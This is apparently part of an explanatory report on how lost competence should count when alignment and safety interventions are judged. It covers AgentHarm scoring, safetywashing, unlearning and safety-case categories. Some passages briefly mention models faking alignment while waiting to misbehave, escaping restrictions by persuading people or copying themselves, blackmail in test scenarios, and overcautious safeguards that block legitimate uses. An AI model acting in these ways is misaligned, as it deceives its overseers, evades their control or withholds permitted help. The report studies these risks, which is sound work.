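Another argument is that developers won't adopt methods that ruin their products. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a paper on improving models' behavior through pretraining data, predicts that developers will favor safety techniques that are easy to implement and do little damage to general capabilities. Leike gives the example of DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator whose cautious safeguards blocked some legitimate uses. Competitors with fewer safeguards became more widely used, though they also differed in other ways.

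The strength of this argument depends on the kind of competition. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes competition on performance, on cost and on the date a system is ready. If the first project to reach some level of ability gains control of the future, a system that is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late. If AI transforms the economy over several decades, performance and cost matter much more, and a damaged model is at a serious disadvantage.

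Poor adoption of a method is a practical problem, but it doesn't show that the method failed to align the model. Governments could require every company to meet the same standard, so that none gained an advantage by avoiding the loss of competence.

The failure view also guards against safety tests that give better scores to less competent models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks agents to carry out harmful tasks. An agent gets a higher safety score the less of each task it completes, so one that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe.

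Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, 0.89 out of 1. It was also one of the weakest on graduate-level science questions. In R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe behavior in records of what agents did, it recognized only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. But weak models don't always score well on safety. Mistral-Nemo did slightly worse on the science questions and scored only 0.35 on AgentHarm. The AgentHarm score alone doesn't separate Llama-3.1-8B's refusals from its failed attempts.

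### Arbitrary thresholds and safetywashing

If success requires retained competence, someone has to decide how much. It seems arbitrary to call an intervention a success if the model keeps 75% of its ability and a failure if it keeps 74%.

Other industries face the same difficulty and still set limits. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an aircraft navigation system that must estimate its position to within 10 nautical miles at a specified reliability. It also recommends accepting a lower probability for more severe outcomes. A developer could set competence thresholds similarly, with a stricter one for a model that advises doctors than for one that suggests recipes. The exact number would still be somewhat arbitrary, but the developer could give a reason for it.

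A combined score can also make a gain in capability look like a gain in safety. Suppose an evaluator multiplies a safety score of 0.6 by an ability score of 0.5, which gives 0.30. A new model with the same safety score but an ability score of 0.8 would get 0.48, and its developer could advertise a 60% improvement on a "safety" benchmark.

Researchers call this practice safetywashing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how easily existing benchmarks allowed it. They combined each model's results on 12 ability tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, into one capability score, then calculated how closely the models' ranking by this score matched their ranking on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means they are reversed. The table gives some of their results for chat models available in 2024, with every benchmark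 scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common falsehoods | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Converses in a way people prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids social bias | −37.3% |
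| TAP | Resists automated jailbreaks | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

For comparison, the correlation between capability tests averaged 67.5%. Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, so a developer could raise them just by training a larger model.

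Researchers used MT-Bench scores as evidence that a model was aligned with human preferences, but Ko and colleagues used them to measure how much competence models lost in unlearning. If the same score counts as both alignment and competence, it can't show whether an intervention traded one for the other.

WMDP has the opposite weakness. More capable models know more hazardous biology, so they get worse safety scores, and a developer can improve the score by making the model ignorant of everything. Ren and colleagues consider WMDP resistant to safetywashing, and they are right that making a model more capable doesn't improve its score, but evaluators still need a separate competence test to catch broken models.

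Later results are more mixed. Wang and colleagues tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 and measured their knowledge with MMLU and graduate-level science questions. More knowledgeable models tended to be better at ordinary agent tasks (a correlation of 0.60, on a scale from −1 to 1) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Knowledge had almost no correlation with resistance to jailbreaks (0.08). With about 40 models, the last two correlations shifted to −0.16 and 0.34, but the margins of error are too wide to firmly establish either shift.

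Greater capability has not reliably made newer models safer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families in the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misbehavior fell in five families and rose in four. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how models apply human rights to people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher on capability than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

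The failure view can largely avoid safetywashing by using competence only as a minimum requirement, so that a model gets no credit for exceeding it. Evaluators can also compare each modified model with its own original, so that a larger model doesn't win just for being larger. Ren and colleagues doubt that such norms last, because researchers have ignored them before when a benchmark became popular. Publishing the separate scores at least lets readers notice when researchers ignore the norms.

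### Safe because it can't, or because it won't

The category view separates two reasons why a model might cause no harm. Clymer and colleagues draw this distinction in their work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond:

- An inability argument is that the robber is an infant and couldn't steal anything.
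- A control argument is that the robber is in jail.
- A trustworthiness argument is that the robber could steal the diamond but doesn't steal.
- A deference argument is that the head of a trusted security service says the diamond is safe.

The case for model B, which has lost its knowledge of viruses, would be an inability argument limited to that topic. The case for model C, which knows how to make a virus more lethal but declines, would be a trustworthiness argument. Only the case for C relies on a good disposition, which is what Christiano's definition of alignment is about.

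An inability argument has to meet a demanding standard. Testers first work out how the system could cause a catastrophe if unrestricted. They then design safe substitute tasks, such as questions about bioweapons development, and train the model to do them. If the model still fails after this training, they have evidence that it lacks the ability.

Many unlearned models would fail this test because a little training brings the knowledge back. Clymer and colleagues list unlearning as a control measure, in which the developer keeps checking whether a model has relearned dangerous facts and erases them again if it has. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models come closer to true inability because they withstood far more retraining.

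Inability arguments are practical and can be very convincing for weak systems, but Clymer and colleagues rate them as poor for highly capable ones. An AI system that could do half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, would probably have some dangerous abilities, such as earning money and copying itself across the internet. A model may also learn after release. For example, training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors might enable it to work out missing steps in making a weapon.

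Keeping a model incapable of harm can therefore require sacrificing more general competence as models improve. Erasing a few facts might still stop some attacks, since even a very capable system may need specific information about the computer it is attacking. But a system could also escape its restrictions by persuading people to help it, and Clymer and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to unlearn skills like persuasion without damaging general reasoning. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly notes that the same ability in chemistry can support both tutoring and harm.

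The best reason to distinguish "safe" from "aligned" is that a model may be harmless only because it is weak. Its good record is then poor evidence of how a stronger version would behave, just as an infant's failure to steal a diamond is poor evidence that the child will grow up honest.

A model that seems trustworthy in tests may behave badly in unfamiliar situations, or it may be pretending to be aligned while waiting for an opportunity to misbehave. For a weak model, a well-tested inability to do harm may be better evidence of safety than good behavior, so the category view doesn't imply that alignment is always the better safeguard.

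Critics can object that the distinction between alignment and capability control makes no difference to someone who might have died in an attack. Developers could also use it to dismiss any complaint about a ruined model by saying they were never trying to align it. Many methods are also hard to classify. Siddiqui and colleagues, for example, put refusal training under capability control.

Defenders of the category view can reply that people deciding how long to rely on a safeguard need to know why it works. Evaluators can gather evidence of this by counting refusals separately from failed attempts and by retraining the model to see what returns. But the complaint about excuses is fair, because calling a disabled model "safe but not aligned" doesn't establish whether the loss of competence was acceptable. The category view still needs a competence score or a threshold for that.

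### When failing a task is the right result

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, which complicates the idea that an aligned model must complete its work. In Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the code a constitution of sorts for the company's future models. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

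Suppose an agent repairing a website needs a password that nobody has given it, and it finds one in an employee's private file. Under the draft, the agent should leave the password alone and let the repair fail. An evaluator who counted every unfinished task as lost competence would mark the agent down, even though it had the skill to finish.

The same case is a problem for Li and Zhao's definition. The agent showed restraint but didn't accomplish what the user intended, so it fails on competence and its action doesn't count as aligned. One way to avoid this result is to assume that the user wanted the repair only if the agent could make it within the rules. Microsoft's more direct approach is to rank finishing within the rules as best, failing within them as acceptable, and finishing by breaking them as unacceptable.

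The ranking can't replace a competence test, because a badly damaged agent would fail every task without breaking a rule. An evaluator could include some tasks that can be finished within the rules and others that require breaking one. A good agent would finish the first group and stop on the second, while a damaged one would finish neither. The failure view therefore only needs to require that the model stay competent at tasks it is allowed to finish.

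### Three hard cases

Small losses, very large benefits and losses confined to one group of people put the three views under pressure in different ways.

| Case | Cost view | Failure view | Category view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-point loss on a general exam | A small tax, if the target behavior improved | Success under most thresholds | Depends on whether the intervention changed dispositions or removed abilities |
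| A large loss that prevents a catastrophe | A high price that may be worth paying | Failure as alignment | Safer, but not necessarily aligned |
| A loss borne only by virologists | Tiny on average, but large for them | Success overall, but failure if every group must keep its abilities | A limit on ability, whatever the model's dispositions |

A one-point drop in a model's average competence score can hide the loss of a whole subject. Most people would accept that drop if harmful answers fell from 40% to 8%, so they could miss the larger loss. Detecting it requires thresholds for individual subjects if lost competence counts as failure, and more than one competence score if it counts as a cost.

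For the large loss, suppose an intervention halves a model's ability but cuts its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 1% to 0.05% (again, invented figures). That is below the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues give as an example of an acceptable limit. The modified model would fail a strict competence threshold, but releasing the original instead would be perverse. Someone who holds the failure view can avoid that conclusion by treating "failed to align the model" and "should not be used" as separate judgments.

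This case fits the cost view more naturally, but the comparison has to include every option. The developer could also prevent the catastrophe by releasing nothing, so the damaged model is worth releasing only if the help it still gives outweighs the remaining risk. The damage may also do little to make the world safer if attackers can restore the lost ability or customers move to an equally dangerous competitor. The category view adds a reason to keep working on the problem, because this protection may not carry over to the next model.

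The virologists' loss is the hardest to see in an average. If one user in 1,000 is a virologist and the model gives virologists 80% fewer useful answers, useful answers across all users fall by only 0.08%, assuming everyone asks equally often. Someone who counts lost competence as a cost would record almost none unless they reported results for each group.

Requiring every group to keep its abilities would reveal the loss, but it could also rule out any effective safeguard, because some of the knowledge virologists need is what the developer meant to withhold. The category view correctly describes this as a deliberate limit, but being deliberate doesn't make the limit fair to virologists or good for public health, since some virologists develop vaccines.

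Developers can reduce this loss by giving approved researchers a less restricted version of the model, as Anthropic does with Mythos. The virologists who then lose the most are those who can't get approval, perhaps because they work alone or for an institution the developer doesn't know.
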